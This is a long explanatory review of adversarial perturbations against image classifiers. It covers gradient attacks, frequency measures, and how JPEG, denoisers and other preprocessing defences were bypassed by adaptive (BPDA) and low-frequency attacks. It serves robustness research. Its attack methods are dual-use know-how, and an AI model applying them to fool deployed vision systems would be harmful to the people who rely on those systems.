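# Smooth, structured and localised adversarial perturbations, and whether they are harder to detect or remove

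## What adversarial perturbations are and how their spatial structure is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while a person still reads it correctly. For an image, the adversarial perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered version and the original. Neural networks that recognise photographs very accurately can fail on such images, even when the change is too small to see.

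Most early perturbations looked like fine pixel noise, and many defences tried to detect or filter out that noise. Other researchers then built spatially coherent perturbations, in which neighbouring pixels change together. Some are gradual changes in brightness or colour across the image, some follow the shapes in the picture, and some fill a single printed patch. Whether coherence makes a perturbation harder to detect or remove depends a good deal on what one measures.

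### From a gradient to a perturbation

An image classifier takes one number per pixel and colour channel, or 150,528 numbers for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, and computes a score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. It computes the scores through layers of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are set during training. Training uses a loss, a number that is large when the correct class scores badly. The computer calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

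An attacker can run the same calculation with the weights held still and the pixels free to move. The gradient is then an array the size of the image, and each entry gives the direction in which changing that pixel value raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

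Here J is the loss, θ the weights, x the image, y its correct label and η the perturbation. Every pixel value moves up or down by exactly ε, in whichever direction increases the loss. An ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a classifier of everyday photographs, on the example image shown in the paper. On MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

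Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output. In a linear model, a perturbation changes the output by the sum of each weight times the change to its pixel. If there are n pixels and the weights have average magnitude m, changing every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the output by εmn. This total grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its positive and negative contributions cancel on average.

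Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that real networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. This explanation has held up less well, although the attack method still works. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks along the line from an image to its adversarial version and found significantly more non-linearity in that direction than in a random one.

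One step trusts a gradient taken at a single point, so stronger attacks repeat it. The standard version is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, write as

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

The attacker takes a small step of size α, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and steps again. If a pixel has changed by more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. It also keeps all pixel values within the valid range. For CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide, Huang and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255. Without the projection, those steps could change a pixel by 20/255. For ImageNet, a far larger set of higher-resolution photographs, they use ε = 4/255.

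### Budgets and what the attacker knows

Those budgets refer to the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any pixel value. The other common measure is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes. If each of n values changes by ε, the ℓ∞ norm is ε and the ℓ2 norm is ε√n. Changing every value in a 224×224 colour image by 4/255 therefore gives an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1. An attacker limited only by the ℓ2 norm may instead concentrate most of the change in a few pixels. Neither norm depends on where the changed pixels lie relative to one another.

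The attack success rate is the percentage of attacked images that the model gets wrong, and robust accuracy is the percentage it still classifies correctly under attack.

Both depend heavily on what the attacker knows. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has access only to inputs and outputs, but can still attempt a transfer attack by computing the perturbation on a substitute model and applying it to the target. This often works, though less reliably. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST experiments, examples computed on another network fooled a model 40.9% of the time, compared with 89.4% for examples computed directly on that kind of model. The other network had undergone adversarial training,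 in which a model trains on adversarial examples to learn to resist them.

When a defence is placed in front of the model, whether the attack is adaptive matters more than any of these distinctions. An adaptive attack targets the defence along with the model. If the defence blurs the image, the attacker differentiates through the blur. If the defence makes random changes, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. A defence tested only against attacks that don't take it into account has passed a fairly easy test. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, leaves out defences that rely on randomness or on optimisation when the model is in use, because, according to Huang and colleagues, adaptive attacks frequently break them and testing them properly takes a lot of computation.

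### Total variation and the cosine transform

The norms ignore how a perturbation's values are arranged, so spatial structure has to be measured separately. The simplest measure is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between all horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels in the perturbation. It is zero for a flat perturbation, low for a gentle ramp and high for noise. Along a single row, a sudden step from 0 to 10 and a slow climb from 0 to 10 have the same total variation, so a perturbation with a low score can still contain a few sharp edges, though not constant fluctuation.

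The discrete cosine transform gives a fuller picture, because it rewrites a signal as a sum of cosine waves of increasing speed. For a row of N pixel values x₀ to x_{N−1}, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, give the strength of the k-th wave as

g[k] = λₖ · Σₙ xₙ cos( (2n+1)kπ / 2N )

where λₖ is a scaling constant. At k = 0 the cosine is constant and g[0] records the average level. As k rises the wave oscillates faster, and the last one changes sign at every pixel. Images need the same operation along rows and then columns. With this scaling the squared strengths add up to the squared ℓ2 norm of the signal, so it makes sense to ask what share of a perturbation sits in slow waves and what share in fast ones. A low-frequency perturbation is one made of slow variations, which a blur leaves nearly intact. The Fourier transform, which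 many of the same papers use, does a very similar job.

The cutoff for "low" frequency is a matter of choice. Maiya and colleagues split 64 frequencies roughly in half, while Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, use "low" and "high" only relative to ordinary photographs. Even if an attacker removes the high frequencies from the gradient, some can reappear in the perturbation, because the sign operation turns a smooth slope through zero into an abrupt jump from −ε to +ε. Maiya and colleagues note that their ℓ∞ perturbations are therefore not strictly confined to the chosen frequencies, whereas their ℓ2 perturbations are.

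### Why the result usually looks like noise

Photographs concentrate their energy in low spatial frequencies. When Yin and colleagues ran PGD against an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10, the perturbations spread about evenly over all frequencies, much like random noise, which makes them high-frequency compared with a photograph. Perturbations against an adversarially trained network shifted towards low frequencies and had a spectrum resembling that of natural images.

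The sign step is part of the cause. If two neighbouring pixels have gradients of opposite sign, it moves each by the full ε in opposite directions, even when those gradients are tiny.

The gradient is also rough before anyone takes its sign. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, traced much of the roughness to max-pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small window. On the way back through the network, the gradient reaches only the position of that largest value, which leaves a checkerboard-like pattern. The effect also appeared in an untrained network, and replacing max-pooling with averaging reduced it. They also found that a gradient without its high-frequency components predicted the network's response to small changes nearly as well as the full gradient. Some of the visible noise in a perturbation may therefore contribute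 little to the attack.

Network architecture can also push perturbations towards high frequencies. Most image networks of the 2010s were convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters, often three pixels wide, across the image. A filter confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a narrow band of frequencies, and Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, argue that this pushes networks to learn high-frequency patterns. They tested this by adding a faint high-frequency signal that identified the class to every training and test image. A three-layer linear network with small filters learned the signal and reached 98% accuracy, while the same network with filters as wide as the image reached 41%. Attacks on vision transformers, which divide the image into blocks instead of using small sliding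 filters, produced perturbations with more low-frequency energy, but the transformers were not much harder to attack.

The dataset matters as well. Maiya and colleagues call it a misconception that adversarial examples are high-frequency noise, and trace it partly to experiments centred on CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks were most sensitive to high frequencies on that dataset, but to low and middle frequencies on ImageNet and the smaller Tiny ImageNet. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, emphasise architecture more. They removed all frequencies above a cut-off from finished adversarial images and then raised the cut-off step by step. On convolutional networks, accuracy climbed to around 40% and then fell to zero as the high frequencies returned, while on transformers the low and middle frequencies already did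 damage. They report the convolutional pattern on Tiny ImageNet too, which seems at odds with Maiya's result. But they filtered finished attacks, whereas Maiya and colleagues averaged gradients, so the two results may not conflict.

The noisy look seems to be a default that an attacker can depart from. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) restricted PGD to either low or high frequencies when attacking models that take images together with text. At a budget of 8/255, the two versions were within about three percentage points of each other in both attack success and how often the model's prediction flipped. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), the attacker alters the compressed code that a decoder network turns into the image. The resulting perturbation is concentrated in low frequencies, which the paper attributes to the decoder.

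### Measuring visible difference

Norms are easy to compute but are poor guides to what people see. *Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Bovik and colleagues, 2004) showed this with a photograph of a boat and five distorted copies, all with the same mean squared error and hence the same ℓ2 distance from the original. The copy with every pixel slightly brighter looked fine, while the heavily compressed and blurred copies looked bad. *Mean Squared Error* (Wang and Bovik, 2009) later listed what every norm of this family ignores, including the order of the pixels, the signs of the errors and any relation between the error and the underlying image. That relation matters because noise that is obvious on a smooth cheek can be invisible on patterned fabric.

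The 2004 paper's remedy was the structural similarity index, SSIM. It compares two images window by window on average brightness, on contrast, and on structure, meaning how closely the pixels rise and fall together. In its usual form, for windows x and y with means μ, standard deviations σ and covariance σₓᵧ,

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ( (μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂) )

The constants c₁ and c₂ only prevent division by values close to zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. The brightened boat image scored 0.99 and the compressed one 0.69.

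LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, replaces the formula with a neural network. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) collected 484,000 human judgments, most of them on which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Distances between the internal activations of image-recognition networks matched those judgments far better than SSIM did. *AEROBLADE* (2024), which uses LPIPS to recognise generated images, describes the computation. LPIPS passes both images through the network, takes the activations at several layers and scales each channel by a learned weight. It then measures the ℓ2 difference between the two sets of activations at each position, averages over positions and sums over layers. A lower value means a closer match.

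Both measures need some care with adversarial images. SSIM rates quality, which differs from visibility. Wang and colleagues say that the change in a contrast-stretched image is easy to see, yet the image still gets a high SSIM score. A smooth perturbation can therefore be obvious and still score well. LPIPS uses distance between network features. In 2014, before LPIPS existed, Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that such a distance cannot be a sound stand-in for human perception if images that look the same to people are assigned to quite different classes.

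### Three questions inside "harder to detect"

Claims that a perturbation is "harder to detect" run together three questions.

- Does a person notice? Viewers can settle this directly. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, showed people two patches for one second each and asked whether they were the same.
- Does a statistical test flag the image? Such a test, called a detector, looks for traces that ordinary photographs lack, and it may pick up what no viewer would. Yin and colleagues caution that those traces depend on how the attacker built the perturbation, and that this has produced many false claims of detection.
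- Does the change survive processing? A blur, a round of compression or a rebuild by a generative model may wipe the perturbation out without anyone having noticed it.

Perturbations that are harder to see are not always harder to remove. Blurring an image removes most of the invisible noise of one or two grey levels, but has no effect on a strong, obvious orange tint.

Perturbations with equal ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can differ in total variation, the sum of absolute differences between adjacent pixels. Suppose one perturbation on a large grid is a checkerboard of +ε and −ε, and another is a uniform shift of +ε. Both change every pixel by ε, so their ℓ∞ norms are equal, as are their ℓ2 norms. A 4×4 block contains 24 pairs of adjacent pixels. Each pair differs by 2ε in the checkerboard and by 0 in the uniform shift, so the total variation over the block is 48ε for the checkerboard and 0 for the shift.

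A simple blur replaces each pixel with the average of the 3×3 square centred on it. Around a +ε pixel of the checkerboard, the square holds five values of +ε (the centre and the four corners) and four of −ε, so the average is ε/9. Around a −ε pixel, the average is −ε/9. Away from the border, the blur therefore reduces the checkerboard's amplitude by eight ninths but leaves the shift unchanged.

People would also tell the two apart. Wang and Bovik made nearly the same comparison using two copies of a photograph. They added 20 grey levels to every pixel in one copy, and randomly added or subtracted 20 levels at each pixel in the other. The two changes had equal norms, but SSIM was 0.982 for the uniform shift and 0.403 for the random signs.

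The calculation shows only that a blur affects the two patterns differently. The uniform shift is still a poor attack. In the linear model above, it changes the output by ε times the sum of the weights, in which positive and negative weights largely cancel, while the best pattern changes it by ε times the sum of their absolute values. Yin and colleagues' results give some support for this in real networks, since their ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model was highly sensitive to added waves at every frequency except the very lowest. An attacker who uses only smooth perturbations gives up some of the most damaging directions and may need a larger ε to compensate.

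## Denoising defences and the low-frequency perturbations that passed through them, 2016 to 2021

From about 2016 to 2018, many researchers treated an adversarial perturbation as high-frequency noise added to a photograph. They expected that smoothing or compressing the image before classifying it would remove the noise and keep the picture, which is mostly low-frequency. Maiya and colleagues later wrote that people had assumed a change nobody could see must be high-frequency, and had taken some early success with blurring and JPEG compression as proof.

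A preprocessing defence applies a fixed operation to the input before it reaches the classifier. Some attackers got past these defences by including the operation in their calculations, which did not require smooth perturbations. Others ignored the operation and built low-frequency perturbations. Only the low-frequency attacks are relevant to spatial coherence, but they are hard to judge without knowing what the other attackers had already achieved.

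### Compression, rounding and smoothing

JPEG compression was an obvious candidate for a defence because it discards fine detail. The encoder cuts an image into blocks of 8×8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of 64 cosine waves, and rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of a step size, which is larger for higher frequencies. At quality 75 out of 100, the standard table for brightness has a step of 8 for the block's average level and 50 for its highest-frequency wave.

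Suppose the checkerboard and the uniform shift each change every pixel of a flat grey block by 3 grey levels. The shift moves the coefficient for the average by 24, which is exactly three steps, so it survives unchanged. The checkerboard gives the fastest wave a strength of about 20. This is less than half that wave's step of 50, so it rounds to zero. The checkerboard's weaker components also round to zero, and the pattern disappears. At 4 grey levels, the fastest wave has a strength of about 26, which the encoder rounds up to 50, so the pattern survives at nearly twice its original strength.

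JPEG compression also recovers less accuracy on real photographs as the perturbation grows. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) attacked OverFeat, an early ImageNet classifier, with the fast gradient sign method and compressed the resulting images at quality 75. The classifier was right on 58% of clean images. A perturbation of 1 grey level reduced its accuracy to 23%, and compression raised it to 48%. At 5 levels, compression raised accuracy from 11% to 26%, and at 10 levels only from 9% to 17%.

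As a control, Dziugaite and her co-authors also took the changes that JPEG had made to each image, shuffled them among the pixels, and added the shuffled version to the adversarial image instead. Accuracy at 1 grey level was then 7%, worse than with no treatment, so the benefit came from the way JPEG arranges its changes and not simply from disturbing the image. They did not claim to know why JPEG compression helped, and suggested looking at the cosine transform of adversarial images to find out. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributed most of the gain to the suppression of high-frequency content.

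Simpler filters included median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and bit-depth reduction, which rounds each pixel to one of a few values. With 3 bits, the eight possible values are about 36 grey levels apart, so rounding removes a change of one or two grey levels unless the pixel was already close to a rounding boundary.

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, compared several such operations and added two more elaborate ones. The first discards a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the image by solving

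min over z of ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

Here x is the image received, z is the rebuilt image, and M is a mask, multiplied in pixel by pixel, that is 1 at the kept pixels and 0 elsewhere. The first term keeps z close to x at the kept pixels. The second penalises total variation, weighted by λ (0.03 in their tests). The other operation, image quilting, replaces each 5×5 patch with a similar one from a database of a million patches cut from clean photographs, so none of the pixels the attacker changed remain.

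They tested these defences on ResNet-50, a standard classifier that gets 76% of clean ImageNet photographs right, against four attacks that nearly always succeeded without a defence. Total variation minimisation and quilting brought accuracy back to between 30% and 40%. Averaging the classifier's predictions over 30 random crops raised it to between 40% and 60%. Cropping and rescaling does little to filter frequencies, and the team concluded that attacks depend on the position and scale of the perturbation. This was some evidence, as early as 2017, that frequency was not the only factor.

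Retraining the network on transformed images helped further, and the best of these defences stopped 60% of attacks by someone who knew the network and 90% of attacks by someone who did not. The attacker did not know about the defence in either case. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that total variation minimisation has to solve an optimisation problem for every image, and that quilting lowers accuracy on clean images.

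### Learned denoisers

A neural network can also learn to remove perturbations. A denoiser trained to reproduce the clean image pixel by pixel leaves a small residue, which the classifier's layers amplify until it changes the answer. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) introduced HGD, a denoiser trained instead to make the classifier's high-level outputs on the denoised image match its outputs on the clean image. This training does not penalise pixel errors that leave those outputs unchanged. HGD won the defence contest at the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) by what *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) calls a significant margin.

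According to *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses* (Niu, Yang and colleagues, 2020), Meng and Chen's MagNet first checks whether an input looks adversarial. It then rebuilds the image, either by adding random noise or by passing it through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and expands it again. Diffusion-based purifiers later applied the same idea with much stronger generative models.

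### Attacks that included the filter

Most of the encouraging figures came from attacks that did not account for the defence. Dziugaite and colleagues recount an early warning about this from 2014, when Gu and Rigazio put an autoencoder in front of a classifier. The autoencoder removed existing adversarial noise well, but the two together were even less robust than the classifier alone.

A learned denoiser is easy to attack because it is a network and gradients pass through it. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) observes that the learned denoiser HGD is differentiable and contains no randomness. The paper shows images, made with a perturbation budget of 4/255, that get past HGD and are classified as a wrong class the attacker chose at random.

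Rounding is more awkward. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so an attacker who differentiates through JPEG or bit-depth reduction learns nothing. Guo, Rana and colleagues relied on this and named non-differentiability and randomness as the strengths of their defences. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published a way round it, the backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real filter g when computing the loss, but substitutes something differentiable when computing the gradient. A usable filter has to leave clean images roughly as they were, so g(x) is close to x, and the simplest substitute is no filter at all:

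∇ₓ J(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z J(f(z), y), evaluated at z = g(x)

where f is the classifier and J the loss. The approximation is crude, but over many steps it can still point in a useful direction. For filters that alter the image more, the attacker can train a small network to imitate the filter and differentiate that, an approach that *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes. Expectation over transformation deals with the randomness.

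BPDA does not require a smooth perturbation, although repeated steps against a filter will tend to produce patterns that the filter lets through. A white-box attacker could therefore defeat many of these defences with or without spatial coherence. Any argument that coherence helps must concern attackers who do not know the filter or cannot compute gradients.

### Searching only among slow waves

In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) mainly wanted to reduce the number of queries an attack needs. They worked in the black-box setting, without access to gradients. The existing boundary attack starts from an image altered heavily enough that the model misclassifies it. It then takes small random steps and moves towards the original image, keeping a move only if the model is still wrong. Most random steps are useless because there are 150,528 pixel values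 to vary.

They restricted the random steps to low frequencies. For an image d pixels wide, they assigned random numbers to the rd × rd lowest-frequency coefficients of the cosine transform, set the rest to zero, and transformed the result back to pixels. With r = 1/8, the search covers 2,352 numbers for a 224 × 224 colour image, 1/64 of the original total.

Adversarial perturbations were easier to find among low frequencies. Random noise of a fixed ℓ2 size, added to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, fooled ResNet-50 most often at around r = 1/8 and least often when it used all frequencies. Restricting the boundary attack to low frequencies cut its median number of queries from 4,020 to 1,128. The attack counted as successful once the mean squared error fell below 0.001, roughly the error from changing every pixel value by 8/255. The same restriction cut the median from 22,389 queries to 12,444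 for a second black-box method, which estimates gradients from the model's scores and aims at a chosen wrong class.

A white-box attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation in ℓ2 did worse when restricted to low frequencies. At r = 1/8 it still succeeded on every image, but the mean squared error was 2.5 times as large, so the ℓ2 norm was about 1.6 times as large. At r = 1/32 it succeeded on only 56% of images. An attacker who has gradients and faces no filter is therefore better off using all frequencies.

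They then put a filter in front of the model, either JPEG at quality 75 or reduction to 3 bits, and used only images that the defended model classified correctly. The ordinary boundary attack made no progress against either filter. The low-frequency version, which required no information about which filter was in place, brought the average mean squared error down to about 0.001 within 30,000 queries.

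The comparison is fairly clean because both versions queried the defended model, whose answers already reflected the defence, and differed mainly in which perturbations they searched. JPEG probably removes small high-frequency steps, so the attacker's queries return no useful information, but some high-frequency perturbations might still pass. This explanation fits bit-depth reduction less well, because bit-depth reduction treats each pixel separately and is not a frequency filter. Perhaps a smooth shift across a textured area pushes some pixels over a rounding boundary, so the local average still changes.

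The team also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a list of labels for an image. An attack succeeded if it replaced the top label with one that had not been on the original list, at a mean squared error of at most 0.001. In their example, a photograph's top label changed from "dog breed" to "close-up", and the perturbation was already fairly unobtrusive after 1,000 queries. The ordinary attack had not found a small enough perturbation after 8,000. The example shows that the attack can work on a deployed system, but the team gives no success rate over many images.

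### The 2017 competition defences

*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) was the most direct test of filters against smooth perturbations. Earlier work had left unclear why restricting an attack to low frequencies might help, since the restriction also gives the attack a smaller space to search, which could help regardless of the frequencies used.

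To separate the two, they built four masks over the cosine transform of a 299×299 perturbation. Each mask kept n × n components and deleted the rest. One kept the lowest frequencies, one the highest, one a middle band, and one a random selection, with results averaged over three draws. At n = 128 a mask keeps 128²/299², or about 18%, of the components. The attack computed its gradient through the mask:

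∇_δ J(x + IDCT(Mask(DCT(δ))), y)

DCT and IDCT are the discrete cosine transform and its inverse, and δ is the perturbation. The attack was the momentum iterative method, which resembles projected gradient descent but carries part of each step over into the next. It had won the attack side of the same 2017 competition.

The preprocessors tested came from the four top-placed defences. Each was placed in front of the same adversarially trained classifier, which all four entries had included in their ensembles. The attacker computed perturbations on that classifier without the preprocessor. The table gives attack success rates in per cent over 1,000 images, with ten steps and n = 128. Untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong answer, had a perturbation budget of 16/255. Targeted attacks, which succeed only with one particular wrong answer out of 1,000 classes, had a budget of 32/255.

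| Preprocessor | Untargeted, all frequencies | Untargeted, low only | Targeted, all frequencies | Targeted, low only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 94 | 42 | 56 |
| Guided denoiser (HGD) | 33 | 94 | 0 | 56 |
| Random resizing and padding | 38 | 77 | 0.1 | 6.1 |
| Shear, shift, zoom and rotation | 41 | 75 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Median smoothing | 46 | 91 | 0 | 33 |

HGD, the competition winner, cut the ordinary attack's success rate from 96% to 33%. It had no measurable effect on the low-frequency attack, even when the attacker had to produce a specific wrong answer. Median smoothing did little better in the untargeted case. The two preprocessors that move or resize the image remained partly effective, which makes sense because they disrupt the perturbation's alignment with the image and do not rely on it being high-frequency. HGD is a trained network with no fixed cut-off frequency, so its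 failure presumably reflects the perturbations it was trained on.

When the masks kept the same number of frequency components, attacks using the low-frequency mask succeeded more often than those using the high, middle or random masks in every setting. A smaller search space alone therefore could not explain the result. A larger perturbation budget could not explain it either, at least in ℓ∞ terms, because smooth and ordinary attacks had the same limit. Two other ways of smoothing the perturbation, a Gaussian blur and shrinking then enlarging it, gave the same trends as the low-frequency mask.

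Low-frequency perturbations also transferred better to defended models. Both attacks computed their perturbations on three ordinarily trained networks and were tested on the adversarially trained classifier, alone and with each of four preprocessors. The ordinary attack fooled it 18 to 24% of the time, and the low-frequency attack 43 to 48%. The low-frequency attack did better even without a preprocessor, so its advantage cannot come only from filters removing the ordinary perturbations. Sharma and colleagues suggest that adversarial training had reduced vulnerability mostly outside the low frequencies.

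The attacker in these results ignored the preprocessor, so they show that an attacker who knows nothing about a denoiser can get through it by using low-frequency perturbations. This is worrying in practice because defenders often rely on attackers not knowing about the defence. The results do not show that only smooth perturbations could have passed, and BPDA gives good reason to think that others could.

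*BlurNet* (2019), which blurs a network's internal feature maps instead of the image, gives more mixed evidence that smooth perturbations can beat a blur. It tests its defence against Sharma's low-frequency attack. With a 5×5 blur, the worst-case attack success rate rose from 47.5% to 75%. With a 3×3 blur it hardly changed, and with a 7×7 blur the low-frequency attack was not the strongest one tested.

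### Where the advantage stopped

The first limit that Sharma and colleagues reported was that restricting perturbations to low frequencies gave no advantage when no defended model was involved. Against NASNet, an ordinarily trained classifier, ten-step attacks with full knowledge of the model succeeded 98% of the time with or without the low-frequency mask, while single-step attacks succeeded 42% of the time with it and 49% without it. Perturbations computed on three other ordinary networks fooled NASNet 65% of the time with the mask and 70% without it. These results are consistent with the white-box test by Guo, Frank and Weinberger, in which low-frequency attacks needed larger perturbations.

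When the attacker computed perturbations on three adversarially trained networks, the low-frequency version did far better even against the undefended NASNet, at 62% compared with 19%. The advantage therefore depends on both the model used to compute the perturbations and the model under attack.

Restricting attacks to low frequencies did not help on CIFAR-10 either. When Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained model at 8/255, the success rate fell from 54.6% with all 32×32 frequency components to 46.4% with the lowest 16×16 and 26.5% with the lowest 4×4. The model's error rate on clean images was 12.9%, so even the lowest 4×4 components caused some additional errors. They attributed the lack of improvement to the small size of the images, which leaves little room for a varied spectrum.

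At 16/255, ordinary perturbations were hard to see, but low-frequency ones with n of 128 or less showed up as soft patches of colour or brightness, although people could still tell what was in the picture. The comparison therefore holds the ℓ∞ norm equal but not the visibility, and some of the attacker's gain against filters came from using more noticeable perturbations. Maiya and colleagues, whose standard budget for ImageNet was much smaller at 4/255, judged low-frequency perturbations on the larger datasets to be imperceptible. Both judgments rest on example images, and the difference in budget may be enough to explain the disagreement.

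### The dispute over frequency

The failure of filters designed for high-frequency noise against low-frequency perturbations raised the question of whether adversarial perturbations were typically high-frequency at all. Maiya and colleagues found that this depends on the dataset. High frequencies matter most on CIFAR-10, but less so on ImageNet. This difference persisted when they used another architecture and when they shrank the ImageNet photographs. The shrinking result is hard to reconcile with Sharma's explanation of CIFAR-10, since it suggests that something other than image size is responsible.

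One possible explanation is that networks rely on low frequencies more for some datasets than for others. Maiya and colleagues trained networks while masking out 90% of the components in the lowest quarter of the spectrum. Accuracy dropped by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet.

They also objected to using filter experiments as evidence. If a blur restores accuracy, that may suggest that high frequencies caused the errors, but nobody can run the opposite test on the same image, because removing its low frequencies also destroys its content. Niu and colleagues had avoided this problem by filtering only the perturbation and adding the result to the clean image, which assumes that the defender can isolate the perturbation.

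A wavelet transform, which splits a signal into frequency bands while keeping track of position, divided each perturbation into one low-frequency band and three high-frequency ones. The attack was PGD against ResNet-152, which classifies 79% of clean images correctly. At a budget of 8/255, deleting the low band raised accuracy only to 2%, and deleting any single high band left it at 0%. At 1/255, accuracy was 18% with the low band deleted and 1 or 2% with any single high band deleted. Accuracy recovered to about 70% only when the low band and two of the three high bands were deleted together.

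The perturbations were thus highly redundant, and the attack did not depend on any one frequency band. Deleting all the high frequencies was not enough either, so even a perfect low-pass filter would not be a sufficient defence. In the same study, JPEG did better than deleting any one band, with 63.7% accuracy at 1/255 and 27.1% at 8/255, perhaps because its rounding also disturbs low frequencies.

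Random deletion in the pixel domain gave a similar result. When Niu and colleagues removed 80% of a one-step perturbation of 8/255, accuracy rose only from 11% to 17%, so a denoiser can remove most of a perturbation and still restore little accuracy.

Later work found that the frequencies of a perturbation also depend on the model. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images from which they had removed the high frequencies. These networks were still easy to attack, so high frequencies alone do not explain the vulnerability. On CIFAR-10, one such network scored 92% on clean images and 0.05% under PGD, while an adversarially trained network scored 82% and 52%. The perturbations that fooled the network trained without high frequencies lay mostly in the low frequencies. A white-box attack exploits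 the frequencies to which the model is sensitive, so removing one range mainly changes the range that the attacker uses.

Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether adversarially trained ImageNet models were weak against low-frequency perturbations because resistance to them is inherently hard to learn or because training had included too few of them. Maiya and colleagues trained networks on perturbations from one frequency range at a time and found that those trained on low-frequency perturbations did resist low-frequency attacks on all three datasets, which suggests that the weakness came from the training examples. On ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, giving low-frequency perturbations more weight during training generally raised robustness but lowered accuracy on clean images.

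Part of the dispute is about measurement. In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) split images into frequency bands, split each band again, and compared the clean and adversarial versions in each band. After one split, the perturbation appeared to be in the high frequencies, as the early literature had assumed. After further splits, they located it mainly in the high-frequency parts of low-frequency bands. Their measure, cosine similarity, compares the perturbation with the image content in the same band, so a band where the photograph has little energy will look heavily altered even if the absolute change is small. Their result is therefore not directly comparable with one based on the perturbation's own energy.

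In the most recent study, *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) examined networks trained to classify images while matching recordings of human brain activity. Networks matched to later stages of the visual system are harder to attack. The researchers analysed the perturbations that fooled seven such networks and four controls, reasoning that an attack concentrates its perturbation at the frequencies where a network is most sensitive. Perturbations that fooled the more robust networks had more energy below 3.5 cycles per image, and also in a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles per image that people rely on to recognise objects. The rank correlation between robustness and energy in the middle band was 0.98.

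The frequency explanation failed a direct test, despite this apparently strong support. The team trained new networks on photographs with everything outside a chosen frequency band scrambled, so that only that band carried usable shapes. The networks did come to rely more on the chosen band. Those steered towards the middle band, or towards the middle and lowest bands together, became easier to attack. Those steered towards low frequencies alone gained a little robustness at most, although they had shifted towards those frequencies much further than the brain-matched networks had. Shao and colleagues conclude that the frequency shift is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations. When they prepared the training images with ordinary filtering instead of scrambling, even the low-frequency networks gained no robustness.

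## Two ways to make a perturbation smooth, 2019 to 2020

Sharma and colleagues and Guo, Frank and Weinberger made perturbations smooth by deleting high frequencies. Two other groups built smoothness into the attack in different ways, and they defined "smooth" differently. Dabouei and colleagues (2020), in *SmoothFool*, wanted a perturbation that varies slowly everywhere, whatever the picture shows, while Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth adversarial examples*, wanted one that varies slowly only where the photograph does.

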